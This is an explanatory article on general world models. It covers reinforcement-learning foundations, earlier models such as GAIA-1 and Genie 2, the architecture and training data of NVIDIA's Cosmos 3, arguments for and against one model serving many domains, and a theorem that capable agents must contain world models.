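# General world models: one model for driving, robots, games and physics, and how safe it would be

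## What is a world model, and what would make one general?

A world model is an AI system that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to actions. A world model for driving might predict where the surrounding traffic will be two seconds after the car brakes. One for a robot arm might predict whether a cup will tip over when the gripper pushes it. For most of the idea's history, researchers built a separate model for each environment or task. A general world model instead learns from broad data and has to serve many environments and tasks.

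*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, acknowledges at the outset that there is no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. The clearest technical meaning comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

### The loop between an agent and its world

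For decades, reinforcement learning textbooks have described a loop between an agent and the world. The agent, which can be a person, a robot or a program, takes an action that changes the state of the world. The state is a complete description of every object, including its position, speed and other properties. The agent receives only observations, such as camera images, which show part of the state, and uses them to choose its next action. This loop is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from a company that builds 3D world models, traces the technical sense of "world model" to it.

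At the centre of the loop sits the transition model, usually written

p(next state | state, action)

This stands for the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 30 metres behind a stationary lorry. If the car holds its speed, one second later the gap is 20 metres and the speed is still 10. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it covers 7.5 metres in that second, leaving a gap of 22.5 metres and a speed of 5. The transition model gives probabilities because the lorry might pull away, or the road might be wet and the brakes less effective.

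A model can predict further ahead by using each prediction as the starting point for the next. After two seconds of braking, the car has stopped 20 metres short of the lorry. If it holds its speed for those two seconds instead, it is 10 metres from the lorry and has exactly enough room left to stop. A sequence of steps played forward like this, in a model or on a real machine, is called a rollout.

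The decision to brake comes from the policy, the part of a system that chooses actions, and not from the transition model. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) treats this separation as the main attraction of world models, because an agent that has learned how its environment behaves can take on a new goal without learning the environment again. The hope for a general world model is that it could be reused in new environments as well as for new goals.

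Real systems usually work from camera frames rather than a list of gaps and speeds. Each frame contains hundreds of thousands of numbers, most of them irrelevant to the next decision. Many world models therefore compress each frame into a much shorter list of numbers, called a latent representation, and predict how that list will change. They also use earlier frames and actions, because a single image may not show something important, such as a pedestrian who has just walked behind a lorry.

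### Why video alone is weaker

A video generator that accepts no actions also predicts the future, in a sense. Given some frames, it produces frames that could plausibly follow. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Video Generation for Self-Evolving World Models*, call this a partial world model, and a line of probability shows what is missing:

p(next frames | past frames) = sum over actions of p(next frames | past frames, action) × p(action | past frames)

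The last factor is how often the people in the training videos took each action in that situation. Drivers who come up behind a stationary lorry nearly always brake, so a well-trained generator will nearly always show the car slowing down. This correctly forecasts what usually happens, but it is of little use to a policy that has to compare braking with not braking, because the generator has averaged over the actions the policy needs to vary.

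Adding an action input helps, but a model can still confuse what accompanies an action with what the action causes. Drivers in recorded footage brake hard because something has gone wrong ahead, so a model could learn that hard braking and hazards go together, and then put a hazard in the road whenever the car brakes. For this reason Wang and colleagues write the action as do(action), a notation associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl that marks an action as imposed from outside rather than merely observed. Their formula also includes the embodiment, the body being controlled, such as a car, a robot arm or a humanoid. A video of an arm lifting a cup can look right and still require a movement that the arm cannot make.

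Researchers can test for the causal part directly by holding the starting state fixed, changing one action, and checking that the right things change and everything else stays the same. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes this test and concludes that methods for it lag behind methods for making motion look plausible.

GAIA-1, a driving model from the British company Wayve, shows the difference between predicting a plausible future and predicting the result of an action. Hu, Russell and colleagues (2023) randomly withheld the action inputs during training, so the model runs with or without them. Without them, it continues a street scene in any plausible way. With them, it generates the street as it might look from a car driven with a given series of future speeds and steering curvatures, which a user needs in order to compare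 two manoeuvres.

### From one game to many worlds

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality, and researchers applied the idea to neural networks around 1990. Modern work draws heavily on *World Models* (2018), in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside its own predictions and then ran it in the real environment.

The environment was a room in the video game Doom where monsters throw fireballs and the player has to stay alive. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second used the current 64 numbers, the action and a running memory to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. A tiny controller with 1,088 adjustable parameters then trained entirely inside this predicted game. Ha and Schmidhuber added enough randomness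 to the predictions to stop the controller exploiting the model's errors. In the actual game, the controller survived for an average of about 1,100 time steps over 100 trials, above the threshold of 750 for solving the task.

That result showed that practice inside a learned model can carry over to the environment it models. But that environment was only one room of one game, and random play had covered it well enough.

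The Dreamer agents took the method further. In *Dream to Control*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) trained the policy on latent rollouts alone, without generating any images, and tested it on 20 simulated control tasks. The third version of Dreamer could handle more than 150 tasks with the same settings, including collecting diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations. This showed that the training method was general, but it did not produce a general world model. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) trained agents separately, so an agent's model of Minecraft contained nothing learned from a walking robot. In their conclusion, they list a single world model across domains as future work.

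GAIA-1 was task-specific in a different way. Wayve trained it on 4,700 hours of real driving, or roughly 420 million images, which it had collected in London between 2019 and 2023. But the model's only actions were speed and curvature, which describe a car's motion well but can't describe how a gripper moves.

In December 2023 Runway, a company known for video generation tools, announced that it would try to build a general world model, one that represents "a wide range of situations and interactions, like those encountered in the real world". Runway's *Introducing General World Models* (2023) described existing work as confined to toy worlds or narrow contexts, and linked to Ha and Schmidhuber's agent and GAIA-1 as examples. Runway called Gen-2, its video generator at the time, a very early and limited form of general world model.

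A year later, Google DeepMind's *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) accepted actions across a wide variety of scenes. It turned a single image (a generated picture, a piece of concept art or a photograph) into a 3D world that a person or an AI agent could move through with a keyboard and mouse. Different key presses from the same opening frame led to different videos. The worlds stayed consistent for up to a minute, though most of the published examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. The controls did not always work. In one outtake, a character does parkour when it should be snowboarding.

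Genie 2 could produce a much wider range of scenes than GAIA-1, but its actions were still those of a game. A world model can be general in its scenes, in its actions and bodies, or in its tasks without being general in the others, so a claim that a model is "general" may be true in only one of these respects.

### Renderers, simulators and planners

Tasks vary so much partly because people want different outputs from a world model. World Labs groups the systems now marketed as world models by which part of the loop they produce.

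A renderer outputs observations, usually pixels for people to view, and its main strength is that they look right. World Labs puts text-to-video generators in this category, along with interactive systems such as Genie 3, a successor to Genie 2. A simulator outputs state, meaning the geometry, physics and motion that a person can measure or a program can compute with. A planner takes in an observation and a goal and outputs actions. With the car and the lorry, a renderer would draw the lorry growing larger in the windscreen, a simulator would give the distance between them and their speeds, and a planner would press the brake.

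These differences affect what a model can be used for. World Labs gives the example of a video model that generates a drone shot over a city. The city looks flawless from above, but its buildings fall apart when someone tries to drive through the streets below. A film-maker may not care about this, but an engineer who wants to train a delivery robot in those streets will.

The essay argues that simulation is the most important of the three functions, because both images and action plans can follow from an accurate state. The case for this is good, but World Labs has a commercial interest in the ranking because it sells Marble, which generates 3D scenes with collision geometry for physics engines.

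The Shanghai team's more basic objection is that the scheme sorts models by their outputs and leaves open what is inside them. One internal model might produce images, states or actions depending on the query, and NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 already fills all three roles from a shared architecture. The team would reserve the term "world model" for systems that maintain an internal representation of state, model how it changes over time and under intervention, and make testable predictions. Many large video generators don't meet that standard. A renderer counts as a world model to the extent that its images respond properly to actions. A planner that maps camera images straight to motor commands, with no prediction in between, is only a policy.

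### Two meanings of "one model"

Most attempts at a general world model use two stages of training, as language models do. In the first, called pretraining, developers train a large network on a broad mass of data, such as internet video. The result is a foundation model, which others can adapt to many uses. A general world model of this kind is also called a "world foundation model". Post-training then adapts the network to a particular use through further training, often with much less data. Both stages adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A saved set of those weights is called a checkpoint.

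When a company says that one model serves games, robots and cars, it may mean a *shared base* or a *single checkpoint*. A shared base is one pretrained model that developers copy and specialise for each use, so the copies end up with different weights. A single checkpoint is one set of weights that does all the jobs without being retrained for each.

*Introducing GWM-1* (2025) presents Runway's first general world model as three variants built on a shared base, its video model Gen-4.5. GWM Worlds generates places to explore, GWM Avatars animates characters that talk and listen, and GWM Robotics predicts video of the results of a robot's commands. Runway describes these as "separate post-trained models". It says it is working towards a single base world model for many domains and kinds of action, but even that goal, read literally, would leave room for specialised copies built on top.

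The next release took the same route. *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes how Runway finetuned a foundation model for video and audio on scenes annotated with timed actions, then post-trained it to respond in real time. Users direct it with free-form text as well as camera movement, a far wider range of actions than Genie 2's keyboard allows. It is still a specialised version of the base model, and Runway lists imperfect long-term memory and loss of detail during fast camera turns among its limits.

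World Labs describes the endpoint as a "unified world model", one foundation model that switches between images, physical structure and action plans as needed. That is much closer to a single checkpoint, and in June 2026 the company called it the field's defining open problem. By September, according to its *Research & Insights* page, the company had introduced an "omni world model" named Atlas and announced that it was joining the chipmaker AMD.

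Evidence that a shared base works does not show that a single checkpoint would. If GWM Robotics predicts a gripper's movements well, that supports pretraining on broad video. It does not show whether the weights that animate a talking face could also guide a gripper, because nobody has tried using them for that. The two arrangements also differ in use, because the developer of a shared base can retrain the robot copy without changing the others, whereas a change to a single checkpoint affects every job that depends on it.

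## How can one network drive a car, move a robot and generate video?

NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 is a good example because the company published the code, the trained weights and a long technical report, *Cosmos 3* (2026), when it released the model in June 2026. According to an NVIDIA developer guide, earlier versions of Cosmos used separate models to generate a world, understand it and control what appeared in it. Cosmos 3 combines these jobs in one network and adds sound and physical action.

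The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, each a fixed-length list of numbers. The design is the same whether a token began as a word, a patch of video or the movement of a robot's wrist. Once developers can turn all of these into tokens, one transformer can process them together.

### Turning everything into tokens

In Cosmos 3 Nano, the smaller of the first two versions NVIDIA released, each token is a list of 4,096 numbers. Text arrives as words and pieces of words, as in a chatbot.

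The model encodes images and video in one of two ways, depending on the task. To understand a scene, it uses an encoder that converts each square of 32 by 32 pixels into a token that captures roughly what is there. To generate video, the tokens also need enough detail to redraw the picture, so NVIDIA used an existing encoder from Wan2.2, an open video generator from Alibaba. This encoder converts each block of 32 by 32 pixels across four frames into one token, and a matching decoder turns finished tokens back into pixels.

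Video uses by far the most tokens. A frame of 832 by 480 pixels becomes 26 × 15 = 390 tokens. A clip of 189 frames, or about eight seconds, is compressed to 48 frames, which makes 18,720 tokens. Sound takes 25 tokens a second, or about 200 for the same clip. Actions take one token per recorded step, or about 80 at ten steps a second. The actions that determine what happens in the clip therefore make up less than half a per cent of the sequence.

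All these tokens need shared timing, or the sound of a hammer could fall out of sync with the blow. A transformer gets the order of its tokens from position numbers attached to them, and NVIDIA ties those numbers to real time, so they increase by 6 every second for video, sound and actions alike. Video at 24 frames per second is compressed to six frames per second, so each compressed frame increases the position number by 1. Sound has 25 tokens per second, so each one adds 6/25 = 0.24, and an action recorded ten times a second adds 0.6.

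### A reasoner and a generator

Each layer of the transformer holds two complete sets of weights, which NVIDIA calls towers. The reasoner tower handles text and any images the model is given to interpret. The generator tower handles the video, sound and action tokens that the model must produce or continue.

The towers interact only in attention, the step in which a transformer moves information between tokens. From each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the other tokens' keys, and the better a key matches, the more of that token's value it mixes into the first token. A token that will become the back doors of a lorry might match well with the word "stationary" in the prompt.

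Between the towers, this traffic runs one way. With R for the reasoner and G for the generator:

reasoner output = attention(Q_R, K_R, V_R)

generator output = attention(Q_G, [K_R, K_G], [V_R, V_G])

The square brackets join two lists end to end. A generator token can draw on the prompt, the reasoner's reading of the scene, and every frame, sound and action in the clip, including later ones. A reasoner token can draw only on the reasoner tokens before it, as is usual in a language model that writes one word at a time.

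As a result, a half-finished video cannot affect the reasoner. NVIDIA notes that the reasoner can run alone as an ordinary vision-language model (one that takes in images and text and answers in text), while the generator always needs both towers. The system can also compute the reasoner's part once and reuse it while the generator repeats its own part dozens of times. But the reasoner cannot detect mistakes while a video is being generated. To have it check the result, a developer has to feed the finished video back in as new input.

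To test how much the generator gains from the reasoner, NVIDIA trained two generators from scratch at Nano's size, one paired with its own reasoner and one with Qwen3-VL-8B, the Alibaba vision-language model that reasoner was built from. Another AI model checked the generated videos for physical errors and departures from the prompt. Videos made from text scored 75.7 with NVIDIA's reasoner and 73.7 with Qwen3-VL-8B. Robot scenes improved most, from 66.5 to 71.3, while visual quality stayed the same. When the generators also received a starting image, the gain fell to 0.8 points, perhaps because the image already supplied much of what the reasoner would have added.

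### One format for every body

Text and video have standard formats, but movement does not. A car has pedals and a steering wheel, while a robot arm has a motor at each joint, and the number of joints varies. NVIDIA's solution is to record the body's motion instead of its controls.

The starting point is a pose, meaning the position and orientation of a camera, car or gripper, written as a single matrix T. The action at time t is the relative pose:

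ΔT(t) = T(t−1)⁻¹ T(t)

Multiplying by the inverse of the earlier pose gives the new position and orientation relative to the old ones, so a car that moves one metre straight ahead has the same action whether the road runs north or east.

A relative pose takes nine numbers, three for translation and six for rotation. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the recording samples it ten times a second, so that it moves 1 metre per step. NVIDIA measures driving data from the car's front camera, with axes that point right, down and forward. If the car goes straight, its action is:

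(0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0)

The opening 0, 0, 1 means no movement sideways or vertically and one metre forward. The other six numbers are the first two columns of the matrix for "no rotation". On a tight right-hand bend that turns the car by 2 degrees per step, the action becomes roughly:

(0.02, 0, 1.00, 0.999, 0, −0.035, 0, 1, 0)

The system describes each rotation with six numbers, a format that Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2019. Three angles would be enough, but an angle can jump from 359 to 0 degrees when the direction barely changes. The six numbers change smoothly, so they are easier for a network to learn. The six numbers it predicts may not describe an exact rotation, so the system converts them into a valid one at the end.

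A robot gripper needs the same nine numbers plus the state of its grip. If it advances 2 centimetres in the direction of its fingers, without turning and while half open, its action is:

(0, 0, 0.02, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0.5)

The final 0.5 is the gripper's current opening rather than a change in it. A moving camera on the robot's head adds nine numbers and a second arm adds ten, which makes 29 for a two-armed robot. For people filmed from a camera on their own head, NVIDIA records the movement of the head and both wrists and the positions of the fingertips, 57 numbers in all. It also rescales every number to between roughly −1 and 1, so that a car's movements of metres do not outweigh a gripper's movements of centimetres.

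These lists still have to become tokens of 4,096 numbers. Each type of body, labelled k, has its own input projection, made up of a table of weights W and an offset b:

token = W_in(k) × action + b_in(k)

An output projection does the reverse. For a car, the two projections together contain about 78,000 of Nano's 16 billion weights, and all bodies share the main layers between them. Adding a new body therefore takes few extra weights, but its projections must be trained from scratch, which requires data.

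*Cosmos 3* calls these values "pseudo-actions". In the braking example from the previous section, the driver decides how hard to press the brake, but how far the car then travels depends partly on the road. The pseudo-action gives the distance travelled, so on a wet road it already includes the skid. The model can predict how the street will look from a car that covers 7.5 metres in the next second, and how other drivers might respond, but something else has to work out whether the brakes can slow the car that much.

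### Choosing which tokens to hide

Frames and actions are tokens in one sequence, and for each task the model receives a different set of these tokens and fills in the rest. NVIDIA leaves the given tokens clean and covers the missing ones with random noise.

| Mode | Clean tokens (given) | Noisy tokens (to produce) |
|---|---|---|
| Text to video | Prompt | All frames, and sound if wanted |
| Image to video | Prompt and first frame | Later frames, and sound if wanted |
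| Video transfer | Prompt and a control video, such as a depth map | Realistic video with the same layout |
| Forward dynamics | Opening frames and actions | Later frames |
| Inverse dynamics | All frames | Actions |
| Policy | Opening frames and an instruction | Actions and later frames |

In the example of the car approaching the stationary lorry, forward dynamics predicts what will come into view if the car makes a given series of movements. Inverse dynamics works out from the finished video how the car moved. In policy mode, the model receives the view and an instruction, and produces both the movements and a video of their consequences. Models that produce both are called world-action models.

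The three action modes are closely related in terms of probability:

forward dynamics: p(later frames | opening frames, actions)

inverse dynamics: p(actions | all frames)

policy: p(actions, later frames | opening frames, instruction)

The policy's probability is the chance of choosing certain actions multiplied by the forward dynamics, which is the chance of what follows from those actions. Learning one mode should therefore help the network with the others, but the training does not force the three answers to agree.

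NVIDIA used PushT, a task in which the model pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, to test how well the modes share a network. It trained three copies of a small Cosmos 3 model for 2,000 steps, each on a single mode, and another copy on all three modes for 6,000 steps.

The joint copy's error in inverse dynamics was 72 per cent lower, and as a policy it covered 77.3 per cent of the target, compared with 74.1 per cent. Forward dynamics became slightly worse, falling from 27.13 to 26.22 decibels on PSNR, a measure of how closely a predicted image matches the real one. NVIDIA takes these results as evidence that the modes share useful structure. That may be right, but the joint copy's shared weights had three times as many updates as any of the others, which could explain some of the gains. Forward dynamics got worse despite those extra updates, so sharing the weights seems to have harmed it.

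### From noise to a prediction

The generator fills in missing tokens by denoising, which means starting from random numbers and removing the randomness in steps. NVIDIA trains it with a method known as flow matching. In each training example, the computer takes the correct value x₀, draws a random value ε and mixes them:

x_σ = σε + (1 − σ)x₀

Here σ is the noise level. At σ = 0 the mixture is the correct value, at σ = 1 it is pure noise, and in between it lies on the straight line from one to the other. The network receives the mixture, the noise level and the clean tokens, c, and has to predict the direction of that line, ε − x₀. The training objective is to make the squared error as small as possible, on average:

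loss = | v(x_σ, σ, c) − (ε − x₀) |²

In this formula, v is the network's prediction. The clean tokens do not count towards the loss, because the network already has the right answer for them.

For example, suppose the correct value for the car's forward movement is 1, the random draw is −0.6 and the noise level is 0.5. The mixture is then 0.5 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.2, and the network should predict the direction −0.6 − 1 = −1.6. If it does, moving back along the line by the remaining 0.5 gives the correct value, 0.2 − 0.5 × (−1.6) = 1.

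When the model generates something new, it starts from pure noise, with no correct value available. It predicts a direction, takes a small step along it and predicts again. Going all the way in one step would usually give a poor result, because many futures are still possible from pure noise and the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average. If the lorry might pull away or stay put, the average is a blur of both. With small steps, the picture gradually settles on one of them.

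Cosmos 3 normally takes 50 steps. NVIDIA cut this to four for its robot policy, where a slow answer is of little use. Different starting noise can lead to a different future, so running the model many times can sample a range of outcomes, as a transition model requires. However, there is no guarantee that each outcome will occur as often in the samples as it would in reality.

### Training, data and size

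Nano has 16 billion parameters (weights), and Super, the larger version, has 64 billion. Both started from versions of Qwen3-VL with half as many parameters, which NVIDIA doubled to make two towers. A third version, Edge, is small enough to run on a device. It came out in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia launches Cosmos 3 Edge model and expands its physical AI push* (2026).

| Version | Parameters | Layers | Starting point | Tokens in generator training |
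|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 4 billion | 28 | NVIDIA's own 2-billion-parameter language model | Not given |
| Nano | 16 billion | 36 | Qwen3-VL 8B | 33.5 trillion |
| Super | 64 billion | 64 | Qwen3-VL 32B | 19.8 trillion |

NVIDIA first trained the reasoner on 22 million examples, mostly images paired with text, and then on 2.2 million chosen largely for driving, robotics and fixed cameras in places such as warehouses. It then copied the reasoner's weights into the generator, froze the reasoner, and trained the generator on 767 million images and 348 million video clips. About 139 million of the clips had usable sound. None of this material came with actions, so at this point the generator could continue a video but could not respond to a command.

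NVIDIA added action data in the next stage, which it calls mid-training, and this data made up a quarter of the training mix. Ming-Yu Liu, who runs NVIDIA's Cosmos Lab, told Axios that action data is what separates Cosmos from a regular video generator (*Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model*).

NVIDIA collected 61,300 hours of video with matching actions. About 67 per cent shows people using their hands, filmed from a head-mounted camera. Driving accounts for 16 per cent, robots for 9 per cent and camera movement for 8 per cent. The 10,000 hours of driving are more than twice what Wayve used for GAIA-1. The robot data includes failed attempts as well as successes, because a model trained only on successful grasps would be unlikely to predict a dropped cup. The four categories do not include keyboard and controller inputs from games, so the data covers a wide range of actions but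 not everything people want from a general world model.

Axios gives the total training data as 20 trillion tokens. That matches Super, but Nano, the smaller model, processed about 33.5 trillion. These figures count all the tokens each network processed during training, including any repeats, so they are a poor guide to how much distinct data NVIDIA had.

### Where the single checkpoint ends

Mid-training produces one checkpoint for each model size that accepts every mode in the table above. Without further training, the same weights in Super can answer questions about a driving scene, generate a video of a robot and add sound to it.

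NVIDIA's previous, more specialised model for video transfer had a separate branch for each of four types of control video: outlines, depth, blur and maps of which object is where. Nano and Super each handle all four with one set of weights, and both scored higher than the older model on all five of NVIDIA's measures.

But several of the headline results come from specialised, post-trained copies of the model. *Cosmos 3* marks these with a star in its overview of scores. They include the best image-generation score, the scores for predicting robot video from actions, and the robot policy score. On images, the specialised copy of Super satisfied 91.4 per cent of a benchmark's criteria, compared with 87.3 per cent for the general checkpoint.

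The model is most specialised for tasks that involve actions. NVIDIA reports action results for driving, camera movement, human hands and robot arms, and it trained a copy of the model further on each domain before testing it there. Its comparisons suggest that the shared training gave these copies a better start, but they do not show how well the general checkpoint would have performed without the further training.

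The robot policy, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy-DROID, outputs the joint positions of one model of robot arm, 32 steps at a time, instead of using the common action format. NVIDIA gave it a new action encoder and decoder and trained it to do this. The policy is the best-known demonstration of Cosmos 3 controlling a machine, but it is evidence only for the shared layers, not for the idea that one description of movement can work for every kind of body.

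The evidence that Cosmos 3 can drive is limited. NVIDIA tested whether its models could recover a car's path from video, classify collisions and turn a map into a realistic street scene. It reports no test in which Cosmos 3 chose a car's movements and then had to respond to the results. The network has a policy mode and a format for a car's actions, so in principle it could drive, but the published policy tests all involve handling objects.

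Cosmos 3 is a single checkpoint for understanding scenes and generating video, but for action it is mostly a shared base. NVIDIA presents the model as a starting point that developers can specialise, and the open licence lets them do so.

NVIDIA has since added more specialised versions of its own, which Joshi (2026) announced in November in *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation*. O’Shei (2026), in *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering*, reports four new checkpoints of 16 billion parameters each and describes two. Sim-Transfer leaves contact and depth to a conventional physics simulator and generates only the camera images. Sim-Bimanual predicts video directly from a robot's controls, given as 59 joint values.

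## Why expect one general model to do better than many specialised ones?

The best image generator in the Cosmos 3 family is a specialised copy of the general checkpoint. World Labs reports the opposite pattern for *Atlas* (2026), a general model it pretrained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data. Given a few photographs of a place, Atlas generates the view from other positions, and World Labs claims it does this better than the best models trained only for 3D reconstruction.

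World Labs accompanies the claim with demonstrations rather than scores. In one, Atlas turns a single photograph of a garden into an aerial view that gets the garden right but invents the rest of the property. With two more photographs, it also gets the cottage and main house right. In another, it generates flights over Stanford University's Main Quad from two to 25 ground-level photographs.

The results are impressive, but to show that Atlas beats the specialists, World Labs would need to give Atlas and the specialists the same photographs and compare every result with real views that none of the models had seen. Even then, Atlas might win because it learned several tasks together, or because World Labs spent more on training it. To find out which, researchers would need to train models on one domain and on many with the same budget. There are also general arguments for expecting a benefit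 from training on many domains, though some of them support only a shared base, not a single checkpoint.

### One physical world

Cars, robot arms and most game characters move through three-dimensional space, where solid objects block each other and things still exist when out of sight. A model that has learned this once should not have to learn it again for each of them. *Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives human examples: a scuba diver's experience should help with walking on the Moon, and a skilled gamer already knows a good deal about flying a drone.

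The diver example also shows what can go wrong. Water holds the diver up but also slows every movement, and the Moon has no water or air to do the slowing. A diver who expected the same resistance there would overshoot. Similarly, tyres and robot fingers both depend on friction, but knowing how a tyre behaves on ice is little help in judging how hard to grip an egg.

In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun notes that scientists in each field choose a level of detail that suits their questions. Nobody uses quantum field theory to predict how a conversation will go, and an engineer studying a wing may need only lift and drag. Similarly, the AI models that work well for proteins are specialised.

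But LeCun also hopes that developers can pretrain a generic model on data from many sources and then fine-tune it on the small amount available for a particular experiment. The diver would likewise need only a short time on the Moon to stop expecting water. This is a good argument for a shared base model, but a weaker one for a single checkpoint for every domain, because fine-tuning makes the correction.

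### Plenty of video, few recorded actions

The Shanghai team argue in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* that the diversity of the training data limits how well a model can generalise. A better architecture or more computing power helps a model reach that limit more efficiently but can't raise it. The team consider only the open internet diverse enough, and they don't expect any fleet of robots to collect equally diverse data in the foreseeable future. Cosmos 3's training data reflects this imbalance, as most of it is video without recorded actions.

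On this view, generality is partly a side effect of having too little specialised data. A company that wants a good warehouse robot has too little warehouse data, so it pretrains on internet video, and the resulting base model is also trained on footage of kitchens, traffic and football.

Researchers disagree about how much of that video is useful. LeCun and his supporters often point out that a four-year-old has taken in about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, slightly more than all the text used to train a large language model. Xing and colleagues answer that video is highly redundant, while text is a compressed record of human experience that includes things that can't be filmed, such as motives and regrets. They want a general model to learn from every kind of data, including touch.

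Touch matters because cameras don't measure force. An empty carton and one full of books can look identical until something tries to lift them. A reader raised this objection in a comment on *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, a post by the roboticist animajumdar (2026), and added that video models also miss objects that are hidden from view. Cosmos 3's common action format also leaves out how hard a gripper is squeezing.

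Plentiful video is a much smaller advantage for tasks that depend on contact, such as pushing a plug into a socket, than for finding a way across a room. Video does show some effects of force, such as a sponge denting or an arm slowing under a heavy load, but seeing the effect is too late if the first squeeze breaks an egg. Developers can add force sensors when they specialise a model for a robot, but somebody still has to collect the force data, which internet video doesn't contain.

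### Events that no single fleet has met

Broad video may cover rare events that driving data misses. Suppose a sofa falls off a lorry in front of a car once in every 100,000 hours of driving. The 10,000 hours of driving data behind Cosmos 3 would then contain 0.1 such events on average. Somebody has probably filmed one, though, and the clip might be in a general model's training data. Even if it isn't, that data will include sofas in other settings and other objects falling off lorries. The data used to train a specialist on one company's cars may include neither.

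The Shanghai team is enthusiastic about internet video but concedes that the most important events, such as safety-critical failures and rare faults, may never appear in a fixed set of training data. Even when they do, online video is a poor guide to how often they happen, because people post the unusual moments and not the uneventful hours before them. Driving clips also usually lack a record of how the driver used the pedals and steering wheel.

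A model can still be useful if it can't estimate how common an event is. Once the sofa is in the air, the car has to predict where it will land, and ordinary video of falling objects helps with that. For faults peculiar to one machine, the Shanghai team propose that the model adapt to its surroundings in real time. This is sensible, but it amounts to specialising the model on site, and it can't help the first time a fault occurs.

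### Sharing the cost of training

The financial argument is simple enough to write down. Let a general base cost B to train and a to adapt for each use, and let a separate specialised model cost s. For n uses, the base is cheaper when

B + n × a < n × s, or n > B / (s − a)

If a general base model costs $100 million, each adaptation $1 million and each specialised model $6 million (invented figures), the base pays for itself after 20 adaptations. Robotics may not have to pay for the base. animajumdar points out that film-making and social media are already funding better video models, much as gaming funded depth cameras and smartphones funded cheap motion sensors.

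The formula leaves out the money and time it takes to run the model. A factory that makes a million predictions a day pays more for each one if the model is larger, and a robot that has to wait for an answer may drop what it is holding. A small specialised model can be faster and cheaper for as long as it is in use.

A specialised model can also be easier to test. LeCun cites automatic emergency braking, which he credits with a 40 per cent reduction in frontal collisions. It uses convolutional neural networks (a type of image-recognition network) to recognise obstacles, and doesn't predict whole scenes. Engineers can test such a system against a list of obstacles, speeds and weather conditions, but nobody can write a comparable list for a model meant to handle any situation.

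Developers of general models can shrink them, as NVIDIA did with Cosmos 3 Edge, and test each specialised copy only for its own job. This recovers much of a specialised model's speed and some of its ease of testing, but each shrunken copy still needs its own tests, as does every copy rebuilt on an updated base. Sharing a general model makes most sense for uses too small to justify the cost of their own. Emergency braking is better suited to a specialised model, because it is one well-defined job and developers can spread the cost over millions of cars.

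### What a capable agent must have learned

The most rigorous argument comes from Google DeepMind. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, whatever its training method.

The theorem applies to a simplified environment with a finite number of states, at least two possible actions and transition probabilities that never change. The agent can see the whole state, and it can get from any state to any other. Given the same goal and history, it always chooses the same action.

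A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have, where δ is the agent's allowed failure rate.

Let p be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state. Someone who can only ask the agent what it would do can then work out an estimate, p̂, with an error of at most

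|p̂ − p| ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's push tips over a cup with probability 0.3, and the robot can always set the cup upright and try again. The questioner lets it choose between two goals, tipping the cup at most r times in 100 pushes or tipping it more than r times. The robot must show its choice with its first action.

When r is 10, a perfect agent chooses "more than 10" because that is much more likely, and when r is 50, it chooses "at most 50". As r rises, the agent switches at about 30, the median number of tips. The questioner can therefore infer that p is about 0.3 without seeing any pushes. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, so its choices give a range for p instead of an exact value.

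A goal with 100 pushes has a depth of 201: one sub-goal for the opening choice and two for each push. If the agent's allowed failure rate is 10 per cent, the formula gives an error of at most 0.048. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition model.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents did not meet the theorem's assumptions, because each failed completely at some goals. The average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

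Real agents rarely see everything, and many choose actions partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases and shows that competence at far fewer goals is enough. An agent that acts partly at random must still learn about its environment, although the randomness makes the recovered model less accurate.

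This is a strong result, but it proves only that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model. The agent may not have a separate module for prediction or use its model when it plans. For example, a network that turns camera images straight into motor commands could satisfy the theorem. The proof also doesn't involve pixels, because the recovered model gives the probabilities of states.

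In the theorem, "general" also has a narrower meaning than in "general world model". The agent is general because it can achieve many goals in one environment. A warehouse robot that could do anything in its own warehouse would qualify, even if its model were useless on a road. So the theorem gives no direct reason to train one model for warehouses and roads together.

This does not hold for short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues proved separately that an agent can be perfect at goals it must achieve with its next action while revealing nothing about the transition probabilities. To tip the cup with its next action, the agent only has to know which push is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

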